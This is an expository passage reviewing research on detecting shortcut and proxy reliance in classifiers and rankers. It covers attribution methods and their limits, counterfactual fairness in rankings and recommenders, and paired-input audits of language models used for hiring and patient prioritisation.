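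The two studies' results can differ because a similarity index measures how alike two maps look overall, while a classifier can use any consistent difference between them. Suppose a spurious network's maps are always slightly brighter than a normal network's in the same 50 pixels out of 10,000. The maps would score as nearly identical on the index, but a classifier could still learn to separate them. Cardozo and colleagues used artificial heat maps to demonstrate the problem. Ideal maps and pure noise got almost the same cause-for-concern score, 0.991 and 0.996, but the classifier was 82% accurate with the ideal maps and 51% accurate with the noise.

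This reply shows that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut nobody is looking for, but it doesn't give developers a way to find one. The classifier needed 70 networks that relied on the artefact it was meant to detect, so whoever trained it already knew the artefact. An employer would have to choose a proxy, train dozens of rankers to rely on it, and hope that the real ranker's explanations resembled theirs. The shapes are also far simpler than X-rays or job applications.

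### Words in a text classifier

Text is closer to what search engines and reward models process. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial words in film reviews and online comments. The label depended on a single word in the simplest version, on both of two words being present in another, and on the order of two words in a third. The classifiers learned these rules almost perfectly, with at least 99.7% accuracy on test texts where only the planted words could predict the label. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a standard test would have missed the fault.

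The researchers then ranked each text's words by attribution and measured precision, the share of the top one or two places that planted words occupied. They tested BERT, a language model from 2018, and an LSTM, an older type of network. These are the results for long film reviews:

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
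|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline for BERT | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | – | – | – |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The best method for BERT was mediocre on the LSTM when the shortcut involved two words. A developer who tested methods only on a one-word shortcut could easily pick one that fails on a slightly more complicated shortcut. Small implementation choices also mattered. Scoring each word by the length of its gradient vector worked very well for BERT, but averaging the vector's entries instead cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46 across the datasets.

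In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained models on data in which only a shortcut could predict the label. They assigned random labels to bird photographs and then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the colours. A network that scored above 95% had to be using the alteration. SHAP, the best of five methods, put 69% of its attribution on the altered area, which covered 40% of the image on average. It did better on watermarks than on other alterations, but worse on faint watermarks than on conspicuous ones, and developers most need help with the faint ones.

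They planted a similar shortcut in beer reviews by changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Some developers explain a network's output by its attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a text. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 10.3% of the attention on average, although nothing else in the review predicted the label.

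Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on the real model, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the explanation finds it. This is also good advice for rankers, where a team could plant a penalty for one university and check whether its attribution software reports it. A successful test is evidence only that the software can find proxies that resemble the planted one.

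### A limit on what one attribution can prove

Better software won't remove every failure. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on background data. These methods are also linear in the sense that if the model just adds up separate effects of each feature, a feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

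The theorem applies to any rule that uses one such attribution to decide whether the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Across all the models the developer might have, the lowest rate at which the rule detects such a change can't exceed its highest false alarm rate, so by this worst-case measure it does no better than a coin flip.

A small example shows why. Three rankers of job applicants differ only in how they treat the distance from an applicant's home to the office, which could be a proxy for ethnicity. One applicant lives 6 km away, and the background data consist of two people who live 2 km and 18 km away.

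| Ranker | Rule | Effect on the applicant | Average effect on the background | Attribution | Effect of moving 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ignores distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| B | Subtracts 0.1 per km, up to 10 km | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | Subtracts 0.5 beyond 10 km | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | None |

Distance gets the same attribution in rankers A and B, although only B's output would change if the applicant moved a kilometre. The move would not change the output of A or C, but their attributions differ. The attribution depends on how the ranker treats people at 2 km and 18 km, which may be unrelated to how it treats people around 6 km.

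The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It requires a feature with many possible values, background data that extend beyond the neighbourhood of interest, and a model flexible enough to behave differently in different regions of the data, as neural networks can. It doesn't cover models known to be linear. It also concerns only small changes around one example. If the employer wants to know whether distance matters at all, C's attribution of +0.25 correctly indicates that it does. The employer would also discover B's penalty by explaining the results for more applicants, since someone who lives 2 km away would get +0.4.

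Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including credit applications and wines. Of the evidence here, these experiments come closest to testing a ranker with named columns. The researchers changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find which features the networks were sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients identified these features about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the example, sometimes did much better. The tests left out categorical features, so they provide little evidence about a column such as university, where the relevant change is from one institution to another.

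One proposed alternative is to change the feature and rerun the model many times. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That many runs is practical for most rankers, but someone still has to choose which ten features to test.

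*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related failure with much simpler functions. It proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attribution fail, and that giving credit to the group as a whole can avoid the problem. This fits the example of the two university columns, where masking both together restored the warning.

A developer can also deliberately hide what a model relies on. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a classifier that decides by race or gender alone but still gets innocent-looking explanations from both methods. This is a small risk for developers examining their own ranker, but an employer shouldn't treat such explanations as proof that a vendor's ranker is free of improper features.

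### When the reader misses a correct explanation

An explanation can identify the feature a model relies on without exposing a proxy, because someone still has to recognise that the feature is one. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this with loan applications in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They took real profiles from a lending website, added a gender and a university to each, and trained models to be biased against women. One model used gender directly, while the other used the university, which revealed gender when it was a women's college.

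Participants saw ten loan applications with the model's predictions and judged whether each borrower would repay on time. Some also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed. Nobody mentioned fairness at this stage. The charts helped people notice the bias when gender was shown, but not when the university was shown.

The charts also made people more likely to follow the biased predictions, whichever feature the model used. In the gender version, people could recognise that the model was unfair and still make less fair decisions when they saw its explanation.

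Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model favoured men, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. In the university version, people who learned both facts became much more aware of the unfairness and approved more women. People who learned only about the bias also became more aware of it if they had the charts. The participants were members of the public, and a developer might have spotted the women's colleges sooner. Even so, a team that has already measured how well each feature predicts gender could easily print that figure beside the feature's attribution, so that nobody has to guess what "university" might stand for.

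### Gathering patterns across many explanations

Reading explanations one at a time makes it hard to notice a feature that turns up slightly too often. Software can do that part of the work. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, built a system that does this for sound recordings:

1. Silence different parts of a recording, see how the classifier's output changes, and keep only the most influential tenth.
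2. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
3. Give a language model the descriptions of 30 recordings from each class, and ask for five concepts that recur in that class and not in the others.
4. Keep a concept if at least three of the six audio models' descriptions led to it.

The researchers trained five classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with a second one, such as applause with laughter. Four learned to rely on the second sound, as shown by a significant drop in performance on recordings without it. The fifth, trained on recordings of dogs with clocks, did not.

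| Target sound | Planted companion | Shortcut learned? | Relevant concept in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | Yes | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | Yes | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | Yes | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | Yes | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog | Clock | No | None |

The system clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts, although "Speaking" is less specific than "female speech". "Continuous Sound" could have led a person to the wind, but only if they listened to the recordings. One of the six audio models identified wind, but the system discarded its answer because it required agreement between models.

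Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that no planted companion appeared in the output for a classifier that hadn't learned it. A developer might count differently, because the system also listed "Beep", "Explosion" and "Crowd Noise" for an applause classifier trained without laughter. The researchers think that the explosion was misidentified applause and that the beeps were fragments of music cut short. Crowd noise was common in the applause recordings, so it may have been a shortcut that nobody planted. A developer who didn't know which sounds had been planted would have had to investigate all three.

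Three out of four is a promising result from a very small test. If the four cases were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 20% to 99%. The study also didn't compare the system with people reading the same explanations one by one, so we can't tell how much of the success came from gathering them.

The method isn't specific to sound. Fayyaz and colleagues did something similar by hand, reading 60 failed searches to look for recurring reasons. For a ranker with named columns, software could collect the attributions from thousands of lists and report features that matter unexpectedly often for one job or one group of users. The method is harder to apply to rankers that read raw text. A favoured phrase would recur among the highlighted words, as laughter did in the recordings. But a preference for long answers is more like the blurred background, because length is a property of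 the whole text and no single word would stand out.

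## What does counterfactual fairness require of a ranking?

A ranker can treat a group unfairly even when group membership is not one of its inputs, because membership may have affected the features it does use. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a standard for such cases. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group and everything affected by their membership had changed too.

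### Following the effects of group membership

The definition needs a causal model, meaning a set of equations for how each quantity arises from others. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the other recorded features, and $U$ the background factors, which the data don't record and the attribute doesn't influence. Write $\hat{Y}_g(U)$ for the output that a person with background factors $U$ would get as a member of group $g$. The output is counterfactually fair if, for every $x$, $a$, $y$ and alternative group $a'$,

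$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a].$$

Both sides describe the same person, with features $x$ and actual group $a$. The left side is the probability of output $y$ with the person's group unchanged, and the right side is the probability of $y$ if the person had belonged to group $a'$.

Suppose that membership of a group lowers a candidate's grade by 0.5 at equal merit. A candidate from the group has a grade of 2.0, and a rival from outside it has 2.3. The ranker sees only grades, so it puts the rival first. Computing the candidate's counterfactual takes three steps:

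1. **Abduction:** Infer the background factors from the data. A member with a grade of 2.0 must have merit 2.5.
2. **Action:** Change the group and keep the merit.
3. **Prediction:** Recompute everything that depends on the group. The grade becomes 2.5, which beats the rival's 2.3.

The ranker fails counterfactual fairness because its order depends on the candidate's group. It would still pass a naive test that flips the group label but leaves the grade at 2.0, because the label isn't one of its inputs.

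The naive test can also fail a fair ranker. A second ranker adds 0.5 to the grades of members, which recovers their merit:

| Ranker | Candidate's score | After flipping only the label | After following the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade alone | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Grade, plus 0.5 for members | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The second ranker is counterfactually fair because it relies on the label. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else, so a price based on colour alone overcharges them. In a linear model, adding race to the inputs removes the overcharge, because the model can then subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race.

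Counterfactual fairness depends partly on how the inputs came about. It therefore differs from reliance, which tests can measure by editing inputs, and from Datta and colleagues' notion of proxy use, which concerns calculations inside a program.

Kusner and colleagues set out to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students, and tried two ways of recovering the background factors. The first method inferred a hidden quantity, "knowledge", that influences grades and test scores. The second predicted each student's earlier grades and test scores from race and sex, and kept only the differences between the actual and predicted values. The prediction error was 0.873 with all the data, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 with the first method and 0.918 with the second. The researchers intended some loss of accuracy because they believed first-year grades were themselves biased. But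 the second method treats the whole average gap between groups as an effect of group membership, so it corrects too much if part of the gap has another cause.

### One candidate's change moves the others

In a ranking, one candidate can rise only if another falls. Suppose the pool also contains a second member of the group, with a grade of 1.9 and therefore a merit of 2.4. If only the first member had been an outsider, the rival would come second. If both had been outsiders, the grades would be 2.5, 2.4 and 2.3, and the rival would come last with no change in their own record.

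The original definition of counterfactual fairness doesn't cover rankings. Silva (2024), one of its authors, writes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that it was never meant to guide predictions that use information from several people, and that anyone who expects it to settle ranking constraints by itself has misunderstood it. One workaround is to make each candidate's score counterfactually fair on its own. If no candidate's score would change with their group, the ranking wouldn't change either.

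In *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020) require that a candidate's probability of landing at each rank $k$ would stay the same if their protected attributes were different. They fit a causal model to the data, recompute every candidate's record as if everyone belonged to one reference group, and sort by the new scores. They handle race and gender together because a ranking can be balanced on each and still disadvantage Black women.

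The method produces a fair ranking if the causal model is correct. Yang and colleagues applied it to 4,162 criminal defendants from COMPAS, ranked from lowest to highest predicted risk, as if for release. White men made up 25% of the defendants but 33–38% of the top places. When the researchers treated the number of prior arrests as a product of discrimination, the corrected ranking gave all of the first 500 places to Black defendants, although further down, each group's share was close to its share of all defendants. This is probably because the risk score has only ten possible values, so lowering all Black defendants' scores slightly, relative to everyone else's, puts those with the lowest score ahead of every white defendant.

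Training a ranker on corrected records isn't enough to make it fair to new candidates. In a simulated hiring task, a ranker trained on corrected records had an average precision of 27% on applicants' uncorrected records and 91% when the causal model had corrected those records too. Average precision is high when the right people are ranked near the top. Correcting applicants' records requires each person's race and gender, which many employers don't have or may not be allowed to use in this way.

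### Fairness to the users of a recommender

A recommender ranks films or products, but it may need to be fair to its users. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, call a recommender fair if a user would get the same list, or get it with the same probability, had their sensitive features been different. Each user chooses which features count as sensitive, so one person can ask for recommendations that ignore gender and another for ones that ignore age.

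The method passes each user's embedding through a filter. During training, a classifier learns to predict the sensitive feature from the filtered embedding, while the filter learns to prevent accurate prediction and keep the information the recommender needs. The researchers then train a new classifier, the attacker, to check how much information about the sensitive feature remains.

On MovieLens, attackers predicted gender from the unfiltered embeddings of four recommenders with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. The version with a separate filter for each combination of features lowered the AUC to between 0.53 and 0.61. For one of these recommenders, filtering out gender lowered NDCG over the first five places from 0.496 to 0.478, and filtering out gender, age and occupation lowered it to 0.457.

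These results show that the embeddings contain much less information about gender, which is a fact about groups of users. They don't show what list a particular user would have received as someone of another gender. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) extends the approach to recommenders built on language models and has the same gap, because it also measures success by how far an attacker's AUC is from 0.5. Another successor, *COPF* (2026), monitors counterfactual fairness in a live system that suggests new links in a network. It warns that its fairness certificates could be misused when their assumptions don't hold.

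### Letting some routes count as legitimate

Sometimes a protected attribute affects a decision through a factor that the decision-maker may properly consider. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because more of them applied to departments with low admission rates. If the path through department choice is acceptable, the counterfactual should change gender only along the other paths. If every path counts as unfair, the path-specific condition is the same as the original counterfactual fairness condition, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes.

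The simulated hiring task from Yang and colleagues shows how much this choice can change the correction. A moving company scores applicants partly on how much they can lift. In the simulation, being a woman lowers lifting ability by 1, each unit of lifting ability adds 0.8 to the score, and being a woman also lowers the score directly by 0.12. The correction for a woman is therefore 0.12 if lifting ability is a legitimate route and 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.92 if it isn't.

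Routes can also run into each other. Suppose unfair marking lowers a candidate's grade by 0.5, and each grade point adds 0.4 to the experience they later gain, because good grades lead to better placements. If the ranker adds grade and experience, the unfair effect is

$$0.5 \times (1 + 0.4) = 0.7.$$

Chiappa and Gillam's method subtracts this amount and keeps the rest of the candidate's grade and experience. Some earlier methods discarded the affected features, along with the legitimate information in them.

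The same choice arises for recommenders. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* that race may influence taste through culture, so removing all of its influence makes recommendations worse and less varied. They argue that recommending chopsticks to East Asian customers rarely offends anyone, while recommendations based on stereotypes may. Nobody records which of a user's tastes come from fair influences and which from unfair ones, so their method infers a hidden variable for each kind of influence. To separate the two for all users, it relies on a small number of recommendations that some users have reported as unfair.

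For hiring, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built *PopResume*, a set of about 60,800 résumés for five occupations, based on US population statistics. They split the effect of a protected attribute on a résumé's score into a part that runs through education and experience, a part that runs through name and address, and the remaining direct effect. An employer may be able to defend the first part as a business necessity, but not the second. Qualifications and names or addresses may influence each other, so the result depends on which changes first. The researchers therefore average over both orders, much as a Shapley value does.

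The researchers tested four language models and four models that also read images, and found five patterns of discrimination that overall gaps between groups don't reveal. For example, if women's qualifications raise their average score by 0.3 and the model lowers it by 0.3 because of their names, the overall gap is zero. The study covers only scores for single résumés, so we don't know how many places an applicant would lose in a ranking. The researchers also acknowledge that features could be sorted into the two routes differently.

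### Disputes over the causal model

All of these calculations depend on a causal model that data can't fully confirm. Suppose that outside a group, half of the candidates have a grade of 2.5 and half have 3.5, while inside it half have 2.0 and half have 3.0. Two models fit these figures equally well:

| Member's actual grade | Grade as an outsider, model 1 | Grade as an outsider, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
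| 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Membership lowers everyone's outcome by 0.5 in model 1, while in model 2 it lowers some people's outcomes by 1.5 and raises others' by 0.5. Even randomly assigning people to groups wouldn't reveal which model is correct, because nobody would appear in both groups. Model 2 is far-fetched, but milder versions, in which membership harms some people more than others, are quite plausible.

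Researchers often can't agree on the simpler question of which variables influence which. *Causal Humility* (2026) ran three standard algorithms for learning causal graphs on the Adult census data. One produced several paths from sex to salary, another produced a much sparser graph, and the third left the direction of many links unresolved. An auditor could therefore reach different conclusions about fairness by choosing a different algorithm. Álvarez (2026) likewise notes in *Implementing Causal Perception* that two people with different causal models can disagree about whether a system meets the same criterion.

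Language models can draft a causal graph, but the draft may be wrong. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), the best model was tested on twelve graphs and reproduced the researchers' reference graph in 51 of 60 attempts. This measures agreement with the researchers, whose graphs could also be wrong.

Kusner and colleagues accept that counterfactual assumptions are generally untestable, and say developers should treat a causal model as provisional. They suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once. In the example with two causal models, a developer could at least report which candidates change position between the two.

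*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses a weaker requirement, interventional fairness, which needs only a partly known causal graph. It compares what would happen on average if everyone belonged to one group or to another. Kusner and colleagues had already objected to such averages, because a system could treat half of the people much worse and half much better and still pass.

### What it means to change someone's race

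Some critics doubt that the counterfactual makes sense. A person's race is closely connected to their family, neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by others, so it is unclear what would stay the same if their race were different. Kasirzadeh and Smart argued in 2021 that counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of social categories.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For example, experimenters randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race a recruiter perceives.

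This reply works well for perceived race, but it narrows the claim. Changing the name on an application doesn't undo years of unfair marking, so it wouldn't raise the candidate's grade from 2.0 to 2.5. To include that effect, a developer has to specify which earlier treatment the counterfactual removes and estimate how that treatment affected the grade.

### Is it the same as demographic parity?

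Demographic parity requires scores to have the same distribution in every group. Testing it requires no causal model, so counterfactual fairness would be much easier to test if the two were equivalent. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that they are nearly equivalent.

They argue that a counterfactually fair score depends on background factors such as merit, so if these have the same distribution in every group, the scores do too. For the converse, they take any score that satisfies parity and define the score itself as the background factor. Parity guarantees that it is independent of the group, so the score is counterfactually fair in a causal model built for the purpose.

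Silva replied that neither condition implies the other in general. Calling a score a background factor doesn't make it one of the real causes of a person's grades. With the same data, the same ranker can be counterfactually fair under one of the two models of grades but not the other. Suppose a ranker scores candidates by whether they are in the upper or lower half of their own group. Half of each group gets the high score, so parity holds. In model 1, a member with a grade of 2.0 would also have been in the lower half as an outsider, so the ranker is counterfactually fair. In model 2, the same person would have been in the upper half, so the ranker is not.

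The first half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument holds under narrower conditions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the admissions example if no hidden factor influences both sex and the outcome. But applicants choose whether to apply, and if members of a group expect unfair treatment, only the strongest of them may do so. A ranker that sorts these applicants by true merit is counterfactually fair, but it will give the group more than its share of the top places.

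Under the assumptions in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), counterfactual fairness amounts to parity among people with the same value of a hidden variable, such as merit. Statistical methods for parity can then be used, but the hidden variable still has to be estimated from a causal model.

Rosenblatt and Witter compared methods on the law school data. Two simple algorithms that convert a student's position within their own group to the same position in the whole population had errors of 0.919 and 0.921. Kusner and colleagues' method based on "knowledge" had an error of 0.936, and their other method had an error of 0.908 but failed a test of parity. The simple algorithms kept the original order within each group, while the causal methods changed it a lot. Rosenblatt and Witter see this as a reason to distrust the causal methods. Silva replies that the original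 order comes from a possibly unfair predictor, so there is no general reason to preserve it. Silva also argues that law school grades are too noisy for any method to rank students reliably.

Silva is right that the two conditions differ, but parity can still serve as a quick check. If group membership is unrelated to the background factors, a ranker that fails parity also fails counterfactual fairness in its original form, which has no exempt routes. An employer can rarely assume this about a pool of applicants, and a ranker that passes the check may still be unfair to individuals.

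## How well do counterfactual tests measure reliance on a proxy?

Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model of how group membership shaped a person's record. Testing whether a finished ranker relies on a feature is simpler, because a developer can edit the feature and score the input again. If the edit changes nothing else, any difference in the output must come from that feature.

### The procedure

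1. Choose the suspected feature and the values to compare, such as university $U$ and another university.
2. Take a sample of real inputs and make two versions of each that differ only in that feature.
3. Run both versions through the ranker, leaving the other candidates as they were.
4. Record the change in score, in rank, or in which candidate the ranker chooses.
5. Average the changes and calculate an interval for the average.

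Economists have long tested human recruiters this way, by sending out matched job applications under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They made 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively white in one and distinctively Black in the other. For each profile, the model output yes or no on whether to invite the applicant to a phone screen.

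Only pairs with two different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, so the gap was

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference between the two counts:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} \approx 186,$$

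which is far above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance. Each posting supplied four pairs, and pairs from the same posting aren't independent. Gao and colleagues therefore resampled whole postings 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

An average gap can understate how often a feature changes a model's answer. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black-named applicants by 3.0 points on average, but its answer changed with the name in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, and most of those differences cancelled out. Some may have had nothing to do with race, since any two names differ in other ways and a trivial difference can change a borderline decision. Testing pairs of names from the same racial group would show how many changes to expect from these other causes.

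### Earlier test suites and current practice

In *ABNIRML*, MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020) built an early suite of such tests for search engines. Each test compares two kinds of document, using many pairs in which both documents are for the same query. A pair counts as +1 if the ranker scores the first kind higher by more than a threshold $\delta$, −1 if it scores the second kind higher by more than $\delta$, and 0 otherwise, and the result is the average over all pairs. They set $\delta$ to the median gap between neighbouring results in the ranker's top ten, so that a difference counts only if it could plausibly change the order. They found, for instance, that adding irrelevant text to a document could raise its score. Fayyaz and colleagues used the same design for the document pairs that exposed the preference for short and early text.

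In *Beyond NDCG*, Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021) released RecList, an open-source package of behavioural tests for recommenders, to supplement accuracy on held-out data. They tried it on well-known algorithms and on systems they could only query from outside.

Researchers now often have a language model write the edits, so they can test properties that no simple program can change. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), a language model rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés to change only the applicant's attitude to AI. It kept the tone professional and had to quote phrases from its rewrite as evidence that the edit had worked.

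A language model that compares two candidates may favour whichever appears first. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés, therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

### How much reliance does the evidence support?

If changing an applicant's university changes the ranker's choice in a fifth of cases, the ranker may be wrong to use university, or university may predict job performance. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) distinguished between these possibilities by inventing patients for whom they knew exactly what each field predicted.

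Each prompt described two patients and asked a language model which one to prioritise. The main version had twelve numeric fields. Eight always contributed to a patient's true risk, and the other four were proxies, whose values tended to be higher in one of two patient groups. The prompt never stated a patient's group. The researchers could set the proxies' contribution to true risk to zero or to a positive amount. The prompt also included eighty example patients with risk scores, so the model could infer which fields mattered.

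For each of 99 pairs, Wu and Xiao gave one patient, the target, the proxy values that the same patient would have had in group 0, and then those from group 1. Everything else stayed the same, and they showed each version in both orders. Let $Z_{p,a,o}$ be 1 if the model chose the target in pair $p$ with the values of group $a$ in order $o$, and 0 otherwise. Reliance is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left[\frac{Z_{p,1,0}+Z_{p,1,1}}{2}-\frac{Z_{p,0,0}+Z_{p,0,1}}{2}\right].$$

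If the model chose the target 60% of the time with the values from group 1 and 39% of the time with those from group 0, its reliance would be 21 percentage points.

They applied the same replacements to two references, the true risk formula and a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the eighty examples in the prompt. The regression estimated how much reliance those examples supported. It is a demanding standard because it had the right kind of formula and the right noise level built in, and the language models were given neither.

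When the proxies predicted nothing, both references had an average reliance of zero. The language models' reliance was about 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Two later runs of GPT-5.6 Terra gave 20 and 23, so 29 may be too high. The DeepSeek figure is less certain because the model often changed its answer when the order of the patients was reversed. Among pairs where it gave the same answer in both orders, its reliance was under 3 points.

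In a smaller check, Wu and Xiao stated the scoring formula in the prompt. Claude Sonnet's reliance was then exactly zero, which suggests that the test doesn't find reliance where there is none.

They then raised the proxies' contribution to true risk over four levels, so that the regression's reliance rose from 0 to 23 points. To measure how far the language models adjusted, they fitted a line to each model's results:

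$$\text{model's reliance} = \alpha + \gamma \times \text{regression's reliance}.$$

A slope $\gamma$ of 1 would mean that the model adjusted as much as the regression, and a slope of 0 would mean that it didn't adjust at all. The pooled slope for Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, with a 90% interval from −0.04 to 0.13. The repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Terra gave a slope of 0.28, which is higher but still far below 1.

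DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies were worthless, and 21 points when they were informative enough that the regression's reliance was 23. An audit that only recorded changed decisions would produce nearly the same result both times, although the reliance was almost entirely unjustified in the first case and about right in the second.

These numbers may not apply to a trained ranker, which learns from far more than eighty examples. The method still applies if the developer has a trustworthy measure of the outcome, rather than a label such as "was hired". The developer can fit a simple model to that measure, make the same edits to the inputs of the simple model and the ranker, and compare how their outputs change.

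### Fields that look like a scale

The models may rely on worthless proxies partly because they treat a higher number as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each of these proxies into four bands and labelled the bands either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes, which contain the same information but have no obvious order.

| Model | Reliance with ordered labels | Reliance with arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
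|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

Ordered labels increased reliance in three models, and probably in DeepSeek too. A developer can run this check without retraining, and it is most relevant to fields that are ordered and differ between groups, such as income bands or credit tiers.

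Field names also affected reliance. Without examples, calling the proxies neighbourhood and occupation measures instead of biomarkers lowered reliance by 7 to 21 points, although the values were the same. In separate tests on Claude Sonnet, an audit that used the wrong set of names understated reliance by about 8 points. A test should therefore present the data exactly as the deployed system will.

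### A null result on hospital records

Wu and Xiao also tested Claude Sonnet on real hospital records of patients with diabetes, asking it to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. The risk formula used nine clinical fields and gave no weight to the two proxy categories, which were who paid for the treatment and how the patient had been admitted. The researchers replaced the target patient's categories with ones typical of patients of the other race.

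The average effect over 1,200 pairs was about 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. This average includes 821 pairs that count as zero because the replacement left both of the target's categories unchanged. Among the other 379, the effect was still only 0.5 points. But very few of these replacements moved a patient into or out of the group on Medicaid or paying for their own care, so the test provides little evidence about how the model uses that distinction.

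The researchers therefore ran a positive control, a test in which the proxy should matter. They changed every target's payer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and gave Medicaid a positive weight in the risk formula. The true formula's choices moved by 10.4 points and Claude Sonnet's by 40.3. So the model that produced the near-zero average can react very strongly to payer. We still don't know how it treats a switch to Medicaid when payer predicts nothing, because payer was informative in the control.

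A developer should run this kind of control before trusting a null result, and should report the effect among inputs that changed as well as the overall average. The choice of pairs also affects whether a test detects a proxy. Wu and Xiao found in early checks that if most pairs differ widely in true risk, the main fields determine the choice and a proxy cannot affect it. A ranker's proxies can likewise go unnoticed if the test pool has few close competitors.

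### Why accuracy didn't reveal the problem

Accuracy was a poor guide to reliance when Wu and Xiao measured both on the same patients. In one condition with twelve fields, the four models' accuracy differed by about two points, while their reliance differed by 16.7. Across Claude Sonnet's conditions, the correlation between excess ranking error and reliance was 0.26 after allowing for the number of fields, with an interval that included zero.

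The models' accuracy also rose as the proxies became more predictive, but this doesn't necessarily show that they were learning to use the proxies properly. Qwen's accuracy rose by 15 points, and 12 of those would have appeared even if it had made exactly the same choices throughout, because the true ranking had moved towards the choices it already tended to make.

### Bias that appears only in realistic settings

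Whether a counterfactual test detects reliance on a proxy can also depend on the surrounding prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applicants whose names signalled race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by about 2 percentage points or less.

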